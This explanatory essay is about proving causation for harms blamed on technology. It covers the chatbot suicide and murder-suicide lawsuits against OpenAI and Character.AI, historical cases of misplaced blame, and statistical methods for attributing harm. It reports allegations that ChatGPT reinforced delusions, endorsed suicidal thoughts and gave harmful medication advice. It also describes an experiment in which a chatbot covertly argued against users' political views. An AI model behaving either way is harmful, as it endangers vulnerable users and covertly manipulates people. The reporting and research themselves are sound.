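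Groups that try to recover for the aggregate harm face other obstacles. A school district can see the combined effect on thousands of pupils, which one family cannot, but a California appeals court refused to revive four districts' negligence and nuisance claims over children's mental health, as Law360 reported in *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

The K.G.M. verdict leaves open how many other users the platforms harmed. The evidence about K.G.M. is consistent with the same features badly harming a few teenagers, doing nothing to most and helping some who would otherwise be lonely. Test cases are also not a random sample, since lawyers and judges choose them from among people who have already decided to sue. A verdict for the companies would likewise not have shown that social media harms nobody.

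### The chatbot death suits

Families who sue over deaths linked to chatbots also have to prove causation one person at a time. Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several such suits, so no jury decided what had caused those deaths. Character.AI was bankrupt by October, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Under proportionate liability, a family that won against a bankrupt developer could fail to collect most of that developer's share of the damages.

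Most of the current suits are against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in August 2025. Seven more suits followed in November on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 a San Francisco court brought twelve cases together in one coordinated proceeding (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Lawyers told the judge in July that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, and Swift expected the litigation to last for years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). As of 1 December 2026, the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*).

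The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. They also argue that OpenAI should have foreseen this. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group representing several families, calls one death a foreseeable consequence of releasing a manipulative, humanlike product without adequate testing.

In the Raine case, OpenAI argued that a full reading of the boy's chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

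Both facts are relevant, but neither settles the question. Earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have died anyway, which weakens the but-for argument. They may also make the harm more foreseeable, since he told the chatbot about them. A chatbot that refers someone to a helpline 100 times could still make things worse in its other replies. The chats give a jury a record of what the product told the person and when, which most cases about mental harm lack, but they can't show what he would have done without the chatbot.

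In a filing quoted by Futurism, OpenAI also argued that Raine's own "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. If a jury accepted this as comparative fault, the court would reduce his parents' compensation by his share of the fault. In the mock-jury experiment, some of the AI system's blame shifted in the same direction. Whether shifting blame to Raine would be an error depends on how much control a suicidal 16-year-old had, and on whether OpenAI could have expected teenagers to break its rules.

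The causal question changes when a user harms someone else. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. A jury could find that the chatbot contributed to one death but not the other. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by Soelberg's estate, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge considered whether a separate suit in state court should end this one, and did not rule on what caused the deaths.

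Hart and Honoré's principle that people favour a deliberate human act as the cause of a harm is a serious obstacle for shooting victims who sue AI companies. When a woman sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence would be weaker if a company had known about a particular user. Victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended reporting the attacker's account to the authorities and that public relations officials overruled it. OpenAI disputes this account, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

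Causation may be easier to prove in a suit over the death of a woman with epilepsy than in suits over suicides. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Doctors know what can happen when a patient stops taking anti-seizure drugs, so if the records show that she followed the schedule, ordinary medical evidence can establish most of the causal chain. The effect of a conversation that slowly deepens someone's despair is harder to prove. ChatGPT also has so many users that some people who die by suicide will have talked to it shortly beforehand, whether or not it made any difference.

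State governments can avoid much of this difficulty. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly alleging that it had claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. A state that sues over misleading claims can usually win without proving that the product caused any particular death, but a win on that basis may not establish how many people ChatGPT had harmed.

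## Earlier technologies whose harms were blamed on the wrong cause

Nobody yet knows which side in the chatbot suits is right about what caused the deaths. Evidence about some older disputes has built up over decades, so the first attribution of blame can be compared with the one that replaced it. British postmasters, Australian benefit claimants, the parents of poisoned children and American drivers were all blamed for harm that other people's earlier decisions had at least partly caused. Juries and the public made the opposite mistake with silicone breast implants, blaming a product for diseases it probably did not cause.

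### The Post Office Horizon system

In 1999 Britain's government-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, entered their sales, and Horizon calculated how much cash they should have. If the cash fell short, the Post Office told them to make up the difference. Software faults caused some of these shortfalls, but the Post Office blamed them on carelessness or theft. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that around 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself.

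The Post Office also sued people. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, repeatedly rang its helpline about shortfalls that eventually came to about £26,000. In 2007 a judge decided that Horizon must have been working properly and that the losses were therefore real. Castleton, who could not afford a lawyer, had to pay the shortfall and about £321,000 in costs, and went bankrupt.

Castleton could not see Fujitsu's log of known errors. He did not know that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. He also could not find out how many other branches had the same trouble. Many subpostmasters later recalled helpline staff telling them that nobody else had complained.

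The law also made it harder to suspect the computer. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on computer evidence had to show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. Parliament repealed that section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, according to Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, speaking in the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The UK government says that since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly. If someone shows that it may not have been, the party relying on the evidence must prove that it was. The presumption took effect just as Horizon was spreading through the branches.

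The barrister Stephen Mason points out in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that a defendant needs little, in principle, to rebut this presumption. But the evidence of faults was in Fujitsu's records. Seema Misra asked for more of Fujitsu's data before her trial and did not get it. A court jailed her in 2010, while she was pregnant.

Even a true belief that a system is reliable can mislead a court. Suppose 14,000 branches each close their accounts 12 times a year, and the software creates a false shortfall in one account out of every 10,000. The software is right for 99.99 percent of accounts but still creates about 17 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest subpostmasters cause another 17 real ones, half of the shortfalls that reach an investigator are false. A prosecutor needs to know that proportion, and can't get it from the system's overall error rate alone.

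Blame shifted to the software after subpostmasters found one another. *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven of them in 2009, and a campaign group formed the same year. Eventually 555 people sued the Post Office together, which gave them access to Fujitsu's error log. In December 2019, 20 years after the first installations and ten after the magazine's report, a High Court judge found that Horizon's faults could and did cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. Most of the others stood until Parliament quashed them by statute in May 2024, after a television drama that January made the scandal a national issue.

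A public inquiry, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), has since examined who knew what. By its own count, it held 226 days of hearings and heard 298 witnesses in person. Its first volume, published in July 2025, covers the victims and their compensation. The Independent reports that the inquiry concluded that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty, and that there was a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

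Compensation has been slow. The Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, a response to that first volume, gives a total of more than £1.2 billion paid to 9,100 people. But the 555 who sued lost much of their original settlement to lawyers and the investors who funded the case, and Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, argues that the later schemes have also treated claimants as opponents. In 2026 a committee of MPs urged ministers to clear the remaining shortfall claims by the end of the year and called for an immediate interim payment from Fujitsu, according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. Headlines in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* suggest Fujitsu's contribution was still outstanding in mid-November. On 30 November 2026 police said they were focusing on 15 suspects. They had been waiting to recommend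 charges until the inquiry published its final report, which had been delayed until September 2026 at the earliest, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

Parliament has not removed the presumption. In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69. In March she offered a milder version, under which courts could automatically admit unchallenged computer evidence but would have to satisfy themselves that challenged evidence was reliable. She withdrew this too, because the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. According to the Parallel Parliament transcript, Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, pointed out that France, Germany and India are all stricter about computer evidence and that their criminal courts still function.

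The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee was more worried about the practical burden. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention "potentially severe consequences" if someone had to prove in every case that a computer worked. The worry is reasonable, because almost every prosecution now involves phone records or something similar, but it applies much more to the February proposal than to the March one. The committee approved some draft changes to the part of the rules on hearsay for ministers to discuss with the peers, but its next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), left that part unchanged.

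Parallel Parliament records that Baroness Kidron asked in the March debate how someone could challenge a system's output without proper access to the system. This may be the most important question in the debate, because a right to challenge the evidence would have done little for Castleton without a right to see the error log. The same is true of anyone accused on the basis of an AI system's output, and even the developer may not be able to explain that output.

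### Robodebt

Australia's government also left people to disprove a computer's figures. From 2015 it ran a scheme, known publicly as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Officials took a person's yearly income from the tax office, divided it equally among 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. But benefits depended on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

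A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then earn nothing for sixteen and claim benefits only in those sixteen. If she reports everything correctly, she owes nothing. But averaging her A$20,000 over the whole year gives A$769 a fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$400 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid by about A$185 in each of the sixteen fortnights, or A$2,950 altogether.

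The department wrote to people with a mismatch and asked them to explain it. If they did not reply, or could not find payslips that were sometimes five or more years old, the department could treat the averaged figure as correct. Officials had used averaging before, but they had usually tried to get the real figures from employers first. The new scheme saved money by leaving that work to the recipients.

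Ministers presented the recipients as people who had taken money they were not entitled to. "We'll find you, we'll track you down," the minister Alan Tudge said on television in December 2016, adding that they might end up in prison. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the planned use of averaging did not comply with the law, but the public did not know this.

Recipients began pooling their stories through a website and the hashtag #NotMyDebt within months of the scheme's expansion in 2016. An ombudsman investigated in 2017 and criticised the letters and the lack of support, but did not say that the debts were unlawful. That year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an averaged income did not prove a debt. An appeal would have led to a public ruling on the whole scheme, but the government did not appeal. Because the tribunal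 did not publish decisions at that level, other recipients could not use Carney's reasoning.

A legal aid organisation finally found a client, Deanna Amato, whose case the government could not end by cancelling her debt. The department had taken her tax refund, and although it then reduced her debt to zero, she continued her case and claimed interest. In November 2019, just over three years after the scheme's expansion and five years after the lawyers' advice, the government conceded in the Federal Court that her debt had been invalid. It then agreed to refund about A$720 million. In 2021 a court approved A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million when further evidence emerged of what officials had known.

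The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an inquiry that could compel witnesses and documents, reported in July 2023. It described the scheme as "neither fair nor legal" and traced the legal warnings through the departments that had ignored or buried them. The computers did simple division correctly. Ministers and officials chose the rule and chose to drop the checks that had made it less harmful. The report helps to correct a common misunderstanding, encouraged by the scheme's nickname, that Robodebt was a failure of an algorithm, or sometimes even of AI. Blaming the software would repeat the original mistake by excusing the people who designed the scheme.

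### Lead in paint and petrol

Unlike the victims of Horizon and Robodebt, who received demands for money, most children with lead in their blood had no symptoms that a parent would notice.

In 1904 J. Lockhart Gibson, an eye doctor in Brisbane, traced lead poisoning among his young patients to the paint on their verandas. American companies nevertheless went on selling lead paint for homes, and the federal government didn't ban it until 1978. *Deceit and Denial* (2002), by the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner, describes letters from the 1950s in which Manfred Bowditch, who handled health matters for the Lead Industries Association, blamed the poisonings on slums and on parents he considered almost impossible to educate.

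Petrol companies began adding lead to fuel in 1923 to stop engines from knocking. The next year, five workers died after exposure to the additive at a refinery in New Jersey. A manager there told reporters that the men had probably gone insane from working too hard. For the next four decades, most research on leaded petrol came from Robert Kehoe, a scientist who worked for the additive's manufacturer. He argued that everyone naturally carries some lead and that it does no harm below a certain level.

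Kehoe argued that lead in the human body was natural, partly because he had tested people in a Mexican village far from traffic and found lead in them too. But the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery, so he had compared one exposed population with another.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had earlier measured the age of the Earth, needed samples free of modern lead contamination for his work, and he found that contamination everywhere. In 1965 he estimated that the average American carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. Later measurements of old layers of polar ice confirmed that lead in the air had risen greatly with industry.

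Evidence that people had been exposed to lead did not show that ordinary exposure harmed them. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues published a study of schoolchildren in two towns near Boston, none of whom had been diagnosed with lead poisoning. They collected baby teeth, which store lead, and compared 58 children with high levels to 100 with low levels. The high-lead group scored about four points lower on an IQ test after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the mother's IQ. Two psychologists who had testified for lead companies later accused Needleman of misconduct. A university panel found errors in his work but no misconduct, and the result held up in a reanalysis.

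No parent could notice a loss of four IQ points in one child, and no doctor could tell which children had lost them to lead. But if the average IQ of a whole population fell from 100 to 95 and the spread of scores stayed the same, the proportion of people below 70 would roughly double, from 2.3 to 4.8 percent.

The United States then began to reduce lead in petrol, which produced something close to an experiment. A national survey found that the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by about 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, as the amount in petrol also fell. Slums and careless parents could not explain such a fall. The country finished removing lead from petrol for ordinary road vehicles in 1996, 72 years after the deaths in New Jersey.

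The industry's explanation, that bad housing caused lead poisoning, was partly true. Children in run-down housing did swallow more flaking paint, and landlords who left it there deserved part of the blame. Severe poisoning often would not have happened without bad housing. But this explanation also suited the companies, because it left out their role in putting lead in the paint.

### Drivers and cars

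Bad driving does cause crashes, which is one reason the design of cars got so little attention. In the early 1920s, according to Peter Norton's history *Fighting Traffic* (2008), American newspapers and judges often blamed motorists and their machines when a car killed a pedestrian. Motoring groups campaigned against "jaywalkers", and much of the blame shifted to pedestrians. When crashes injured people inside cars, people usually blamed the reckless driver, or "the nut behind the wheel". Safety campaigns focused on education and policing.

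Hugh DeHaven survived a plane crash as a trainee pilot in the First World War and thought that part of his own seat belt had injured him. In 1942 he published a study of people who had survived falls from great heights, which suggested that the body can withstand large forces if something spreads them out and slows the body gradually. In the 1950s his group at Cornell University collected police and hospital reports on thousands of car crashes to find out what had injured the people in them, rather than what had caused the crashes. The sources of injury included rigid steering columns, hard dashboards, and doors that flew open and let people fall out.

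A driver's mistake can cause a crash that would have been survivable without a bad steering column, which makes both the mistake and the column but-for causes of the death. A police report that stops at the mistake is accurate, but it gives readers no reason to change the column. Safety investigators in Tempe also looked beyond the driver when they examined the emergency braking that Uber had switched off.

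DeHaven's findings were public by the mid-1950s, but manufacturers made few of the changes the findings supported. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader brought the engineering evidence to a wide audience in *Unsafe at Any Speed*. General Motors hired private detectives to look into Nader's personal life, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing in March 1966. Six months later, Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a case about a man whose head was injured when a collision drove his steering column backwards, the appeals court held that carmakers must take reasonable care to limit injuries in crashes, because they can foresee that crashes will happen.

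Nader's best-known accusation has held up less well than his general argument. He devoted his first chapter to the Chevrolet Corvair, which he said was liable to go out of control on corners. In 1972 the new federal safety agency reported that the early Corvair handled at least as well as some similar cars of its time. Nader's campaign largely corrected one mistake about where blame belonged, but it may have introduced a smaller one by singling out the Corvair.

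In 2015 Charles Kahane, a statistician at the same agency, estimated that vehicle safety technology had saved about 613,000 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts accounted for more than half of those lives, and they work only if people wear them, so the estimate doesn't support ignoring drivers' behavior either.

The older habit of blaming drivers persists in the use of one statistic. In 2015 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reported that the "critical reason" for 94 percent of a large sample of crashes lay with the driver. Supporters of self-driving cars have often cited this as the share of crashes caused by human error. But the agency defined the critical reason as the last failure in the chain of events before the crash, and the figure is high partly because drivers come last in that chain. The agency warned readers not to treat the critical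 reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

### Silicone breast implants

American surgeons began using silicone breast implants in the early 1960s, before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had the power to demand evidence that they were safe. By the 1980s doctors were reporting connective tissue diseases, such as lupus and scleroderma, in women with implants. In these diseases the immune system attacks the body's own tissue. A television programme in December 1990 spread the fear widely. A year later a San Francisco jury awarded $7.3 million to Mariann Hopkins, who blamed her disease on implants from Dow Corning. In 1992 the FDA restricted the use of the implants. Its commissioner, David Kessler, said that the manufacturers had failed to show that implants were safe, but many people understood this as a finding that they were dangerous.

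Internal documents, which played a large part in these cases, showed that Dow Corning had tested the implants poorly and that some of its staff were worried. A jury could fairly conclude from them that the company had been careless, but they could not show whether silicone caused lupus, because the company had not done the research needed to find out.

In April 1994 the manufacturers of silicone breast implants agreed to a settlement of $4.25 billion, and more than 400,000 women registered for it. Two months later, researchers at the Mayo Clinic published the first large study with a proper comparison group. It compared 749 women in one Minnesota county who had received implants with 1,498 similar women who had not. Five women with implants and ten without developed a connective tissue disease, which is the same rate. With so few cases, the study could not exclude a risk almost three times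 as high. One of the larger studies that followed, with almost 400,000 women, found about 24 percent more disease among those with implants, but it relied on women's own reports of their diagnoses at a time when the alleged link was in the news.

Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in May 1995. In 1998 a panel of scientists appointed by the judge in charge of the federal cases found no good evidence that silicone breast implants caused systemic disease. A committee of the Institute of Medicine reviewed the research as a whole and reached the same conclusion in 1999, about seven and a half years after the Hopkins verdict. The company's bankruptcy plan still set aside more than $2 billion for women with implants.

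Coincidence could explain why so many people saw a link between breast implants and connective tissue disease, as Marcia Angell, then the executive editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, showed in *Science on Trial* (1996). About 1 percent of American women had implants and about 1 percent had a connective tissue disease. If the two were unrelated, 1 woman in 10,000 would have both by chance. That is 10,000 women in a population of 100 million, each of whom could truthfully say that she got the implant first and became ill afterwards.

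Some of the payments were justified, because the implants did injure people. The Institute of Medicine found that ruptures, infections and painful hardening around the implant were common. The FDA let silicone implants back onto the general market in 2006, but it later linked implants, mainly those with a textured surface, to a rare cancer of the immune system. In 2019 one manufacturer withdrew its textured models worldwide. Some more recent studies have also reported higher rates of certain autoimmune diseases, although the FDA has questioned their methods.

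Wrongly blaming the implants also harmed women. Some had their implants surgically removed because they feared a disease the implants were not causing, and those who were already ill spent years pursuing what was probably the wrong explanation.

### Which evidence corrected the blame

Pooled complaints helped expose Horizon and Robodebt because each victim had a specific figure to dispute. Once subpostmasters compared notes, they could see that hundreds of previously honest people had supposedly started stealing after the same software arrived. Pooling complaints about implants made matters worse. Lawyers and journalists could gather thousands of women who had both an implant and a disease, but they couldn't tell a pattern from coincidence without knowing how many women had the disease and no implant. Parents of children exposed to lead had no complaints to pool.

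Comparison groups settled the question about implants and largely settled the one about lead. But a comparison fails if the supposedly unexposed group is exposed too, as Kehoe's villagers were. People who study AI systems may soon have this problem, as it becomes harder to find anyone whose job applications, news or medical care have involved no AI.

Documents are most useful for proving what a party knew. The legal advice on Robodebt showed that officials had reason to doubt the scheme before it began. Documents can prove causation only when they record how the harm happened, as Fujitsu's error log did for false shortfalls. Jurors seem to have treated the worries recorded in Dow Corning's memos as evidence of harm.

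In both the Robodebt and Horizon cases, the main correction came from a court, which established in late 2019 that the debts or shortfalls could not be trusted. The later inquiries, which had the legal power to demand evidence, worked out who inside these large organisations had known and done nothing, which the lawsuits had not done. Such findings can move blame from an institution in general to particular people upstream, which is probably why police were waiting for the Horizon inquiry's final report.

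In the insurance example, pooled complaints alone would be poor evidence, because the tools caused only one in five wrongful refusals. The claimants would need the insurers' error rates from before and after they adopted the tools, and a court or regulator might have to compel the insurers to produce them.

### The cases that nobody found

These five errors are famous because someone found them, so they can't show how often people blame the wrong cause or how likely anyone is to notice. The known delays before correction are also probably shorter than the typical one, because an error that began in 1990 and will take 60 years to discover is not yet in any history book.

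The Post Office's Capture software shows how easily a case can go unnoticed, since probably nobody would have looked into it without the Horizon scandal. Some branches used Capture before Horizon, running it on single computers from floppy disks. Like Horizon, it had faults, and the Post Office prosecuted people over shortfalls. Lord Beamish, who helped to expose the case, told the Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office had at first had no information about the system, and that campaigners had to reconstruct the details from people who came forward. He put the number of cases at fewer than 30, according to Parallel Parliament. The first was only then reaching the Court of Appeal, some three decades after the events.

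False accusations against a technology may be even more likely to go unnoticed. A wrongly convicted subpostmaster has every reason to keep fighting. A manufacturer facing billions of dollars in claims had every reason to fight too, and it could also pay for research. But when a mistaken fear leads people to give up a useful product, those who would have benefited usually don't know it.

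## Estimating harm that no single case can prove

Studies comparing women with and without silicone implants largely cleared the implants, but did not explain what had made any particular woman ill. Such comparisons can also establish that a product does cause harm, even when none of the people harmed could prove in court that it had harmed them.

### Certain for the group, unlikely for each member

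In the insurance example, the share of valid claims that insurers wrongly refuse rises from 4 to 5 percent when the screening tools arrive. Epidemiologists would describe this as a relative risk, the rate with an exposure divided by the rate without it. Here it is 5/4, or 1.25. From the relative risk (RR) they can calculate the excess fraction, which is the share of cases in the exposed group above the number expected without the exposure:

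excess fraction = (RR − 1) / RR = (1.25 − 1) / 1.25 = 20 percent

Twenty percent of 50,000 wrongful refusals is 10,000. A regulator who has these figures and good reason to think nothing else changed can be confident that the tools did a great deal of harm.

A court hearing one claimant's case against a vendor needs the probability of causation, which is the chance that the tool caused that particular refusal. If the court uses the excess fraction, each of the 50,000 claimants has a 20 percent chance, which falls short of "more likely than not". The excess fraction passes 50 percent only when the relative risk is above 2. Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog, quotes a 2001 handbook chapter that equates a relative risk above 2 with causation being more likely than not, and some American courts have used this as a threshold. Under that threshold, the vendor of a tool that raised wrongful refusals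 by 90 percent would owe nothing, while the vendor of one that raised them by 110 percent would be liable to every claimant, including the nearly half whose claims the insurer would have refused anyway. Paying claimants in proportion to the probability of causation would avoid this sharp cutoff.

The 20 percent figure also assumes that the tools never prevented a wrongful refusal. Suppose they prevented 5,000 that tired reviewers would have made, and caused 15,000 new ones. The total is still 40,000 − 5,000 + 15,000 = 50,000, and the relative risk is still 1.25, but the tools caused 15,000 of the 50,000 refusals, or 30 percent. If they prevented 20,000 and caused 30,000, the share is 60 percent, and the average claimant should win. The totals are consistent with the tools having caused anywhere from 10,000 to 50,000 refusals, so 20 percent is a minimum.

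A cause can also contribute to a harm without adding a case. In 1988 the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins distinguished cases that would not have occurred without an exposure from cases in which the exposure played some causal role. A tool's false flag might lead a reviewer to refuse a file that she would have refused anyway for another bad reason. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example of two people exposed to a hazard, each with an unexposed twin. One exposed person dies early because of the hazard, and his twin dies later but before the study ends. The other pair survive. Half of each group has died, so the relative risk is 1 and the excess fraction is zero, although the hazard brought forward the only death in the exposed group. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls it a common fallacy to treat the excess fraction as the probability of causation.

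Better records can separate claimants whom an average groups together. Suppose the insurers kept every flag, and only 16,000 of the 50,000 wrongful refusals followed a flag. If the tools influence reviewers only through flags and prevented no wrongful refusals, the tools caused 10,000 of those 16,000, or 62.5 percent. Claimants with a flag on file would then pass the threshold, and the other 34,000 would have no case against the vendor.

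### What one reviewer can see

A reviewer who decides 500 valid claims a year would wrongly refuse an average of 20 before the tool arrived and 25 afterwards. The yearly count often varies by four or five by chance. Even if someone told reviewers which refusals were wrong, about a quarter of them would see their count stay the same or fall. An experienced reviewer could therefore honestly say that the tool had made no difference.

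A trial that could detect the change would have to be much bigger. Researchers usually want 80 percent power, meaning that if the effect is real, the trial has an 80 percent chance of finding it. They also usually accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. For two groups of equal size, these choices give roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where n is the number of claims in each group and p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. With rates of 0.04 and 0.05, this is 7.85 × 0.0859 / 0.0001, or about 6,700 valid claims in each group. One reviewer would need almost 27 years to decide that many claims in both groups together. An industry that handles a million a year gets through them in about five days, but someone would have to recheck the decisions.

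### Deciding whether the tools were the cause

A large sample rules out chance but not other explanations, such as a cut in reviewers' time per file in the same month. In a 1965 lecture, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider when judging whether an association is causal. *Acute hepatitis of unknown aetiology in children* briefly defines them for a medical investigation. They might apply to the insurance example as follows.

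| Consideration | Evidence that would point to the tools |
|---|---|
| Strength | Wrongful refusals rise several-fold |
| Consistency | Different insurers and different methods show the same rise |
| Specificity | Only the types of claim that the tools screen are affected |
| Temporality | The rise begins after the tools arrive |
| Gradient | Insurers that set the tools to flag more claims make more wrongful refusals |
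| Plausibility | Reviewers with ninety seconds have little choice but to follow a flag |
| Coherence | The explanation fits what else is known about claims handling |
| Experiment | Wrongful refusals fall when an insurer switches its tool off |
| Analogy | Similar tools have had similar effects in lending |

Hill did not mean this as a checklist. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* quotes his warning that these were not "hard and fast rules of evidence". *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* criticizes teachers for presenting them as a checklist anyway, without any method for deciding when to tick a box or how to add up the ticks.

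Hill's reasoning about smoking shows how he meant people to use these viewpoints. Smokers died of lung cancer at nine or ten times the rate of non-smokers. Any rival explanation would have to involve some other feature of life closely tied to smoking and to the amount people smoked, and Hill thought investigators would easily have noticed it. That argument is weak for a relative risk of 1.25, because a modest increase in workload could produce the same rise. Investigators would have to rely mostly on gradient, specificity and experiment. Hill also gave more weight to similar results from quite different methods than to repetitions of the same study, so an audit of old files would add more to a complaint survey than a second complaint survey would.

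### Heatwaves and the fraction of attributable risk

Climate scientists have a similar problem, because severe heatwaves also happened before industrial emissions. They run climate models many times with human emissions and many times without, and count how often each set produces a heatwave as severe as the real one. If the probability is P₁ with emissions and P₀ without, the fraction of attributable risk is 1 − P₀/P₁, which is the same quantity as the excess fraction. In 2004 Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Myles Allen studied the 2003 European heatwave. They were more than 90 percent confident that human influence had at least doubled the risk of such heat, which corresponds to a fraction of at least one half.

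Some later estimates are far higher. Researchers found that the heatwave in the American north-west in June 2021 would have been at least 150 times rarer without human-caused warming, so the fraction is at least 1 − 1/150, or 99.3 percent. In 2025 the daughter of a woman who died in Seattle during that heatwave sued several oil companies. The fraction covers everyone's emissions, and no oil company produced more than a few percent of them. If one defendant had produced them all, a fraction this high would easily meet the courts' usual standard.

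Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German energy company RWE for about 0.5 percent of the cost of protecting his home from a glacial lake, roughly RWE's share of the world's industrial emissions. In May 2025 an appeals court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for damage on another continent. But it dismissed his claim because it estimated only about a 1 percent chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years.

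The arithmetic is easy to apply to AI, but the method of finding P₀ is not. Climate researchers can simulate a world without emissions because they understand the physics and can test their models against past weather. Nobody has a comparable model of an electorate or a labour market without AI. The effects of individual AI tools, though, are easier to test than those of emissions. An insurer can give reviewers a few thousand old files and have them decide again without the tool, while climate researchers can't rerun the summer of 2003 without emissions.

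AI systems also change much faster than cigarettes or the climate. If a vendor replaces its model every three months and an insurer handles 3,000 valid claims in that time, no version will be in use long enough for a large enough trial. Researchers would have to pool several versions, and a bad one could go unnoticed among good ones.

Unexposed people are also scarce. If half the claims in the supposedly tool-free group go to reviewers who are using a similar tool on their own initiative, the error rate in that group becomes 4.5 percent, the relative risk falls from 1.25 to 1.11, and the estimated harm halves. The trial would then need about 28,000 claims in each group to detect this smaller difference.

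### A chatbot that argued covertly

If a company secretly instructed its chatbot to favour some policy, no user could show that the chatbot had changed their mind. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured the effect across a group instead. They built their own chatbot platform, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and let them get used to it for four weeks. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for the next eight weeks.

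In one group, the chatbot argued against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, that would be a shift of about 1 percentage point (95 percent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation moved opinion by 21 points (interval 16.9 to 24.9).

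The covert effect was barely detectable on the full scale, and the 1-point figure could easily be due to chance. Detecting a shift that small with the insurance trial's 80 percent power would have required roughly 37,000 people to finish the study, but only 2,566 did. Yet if all the voters in an electorate of a million used such a chatbot, 1 point would be 10,000 votes.

The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and conversation starters to create more openings. Rarity doesn't explain everything, because Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who did receive the arguments at only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation.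 People whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but their views shifted no more. In Hill's terms, the lack of a gradient counts slightly against a causal effect, although a gradient would be hard to detect in an effect this small.

Anyone who multiplied the 21 points by the number of chatbot users would therefore blame AI for far more political change than it is likely to cause this way. But AI could also be more persuasive than it was in the experiment, which used a mild instruction, because a company could train a model to persuade. The participants also knew they were in a study. Other features probably made persuasion easier, including an issue on which few people have firm views and payments for having at least ten conversations a week.

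Covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so auditors who regularly ask it the same questions could notice a new slant without measuring anyone's opinions. They would then have evidence of what the company had tried to do, which matters for blame even if the effect was tiny.

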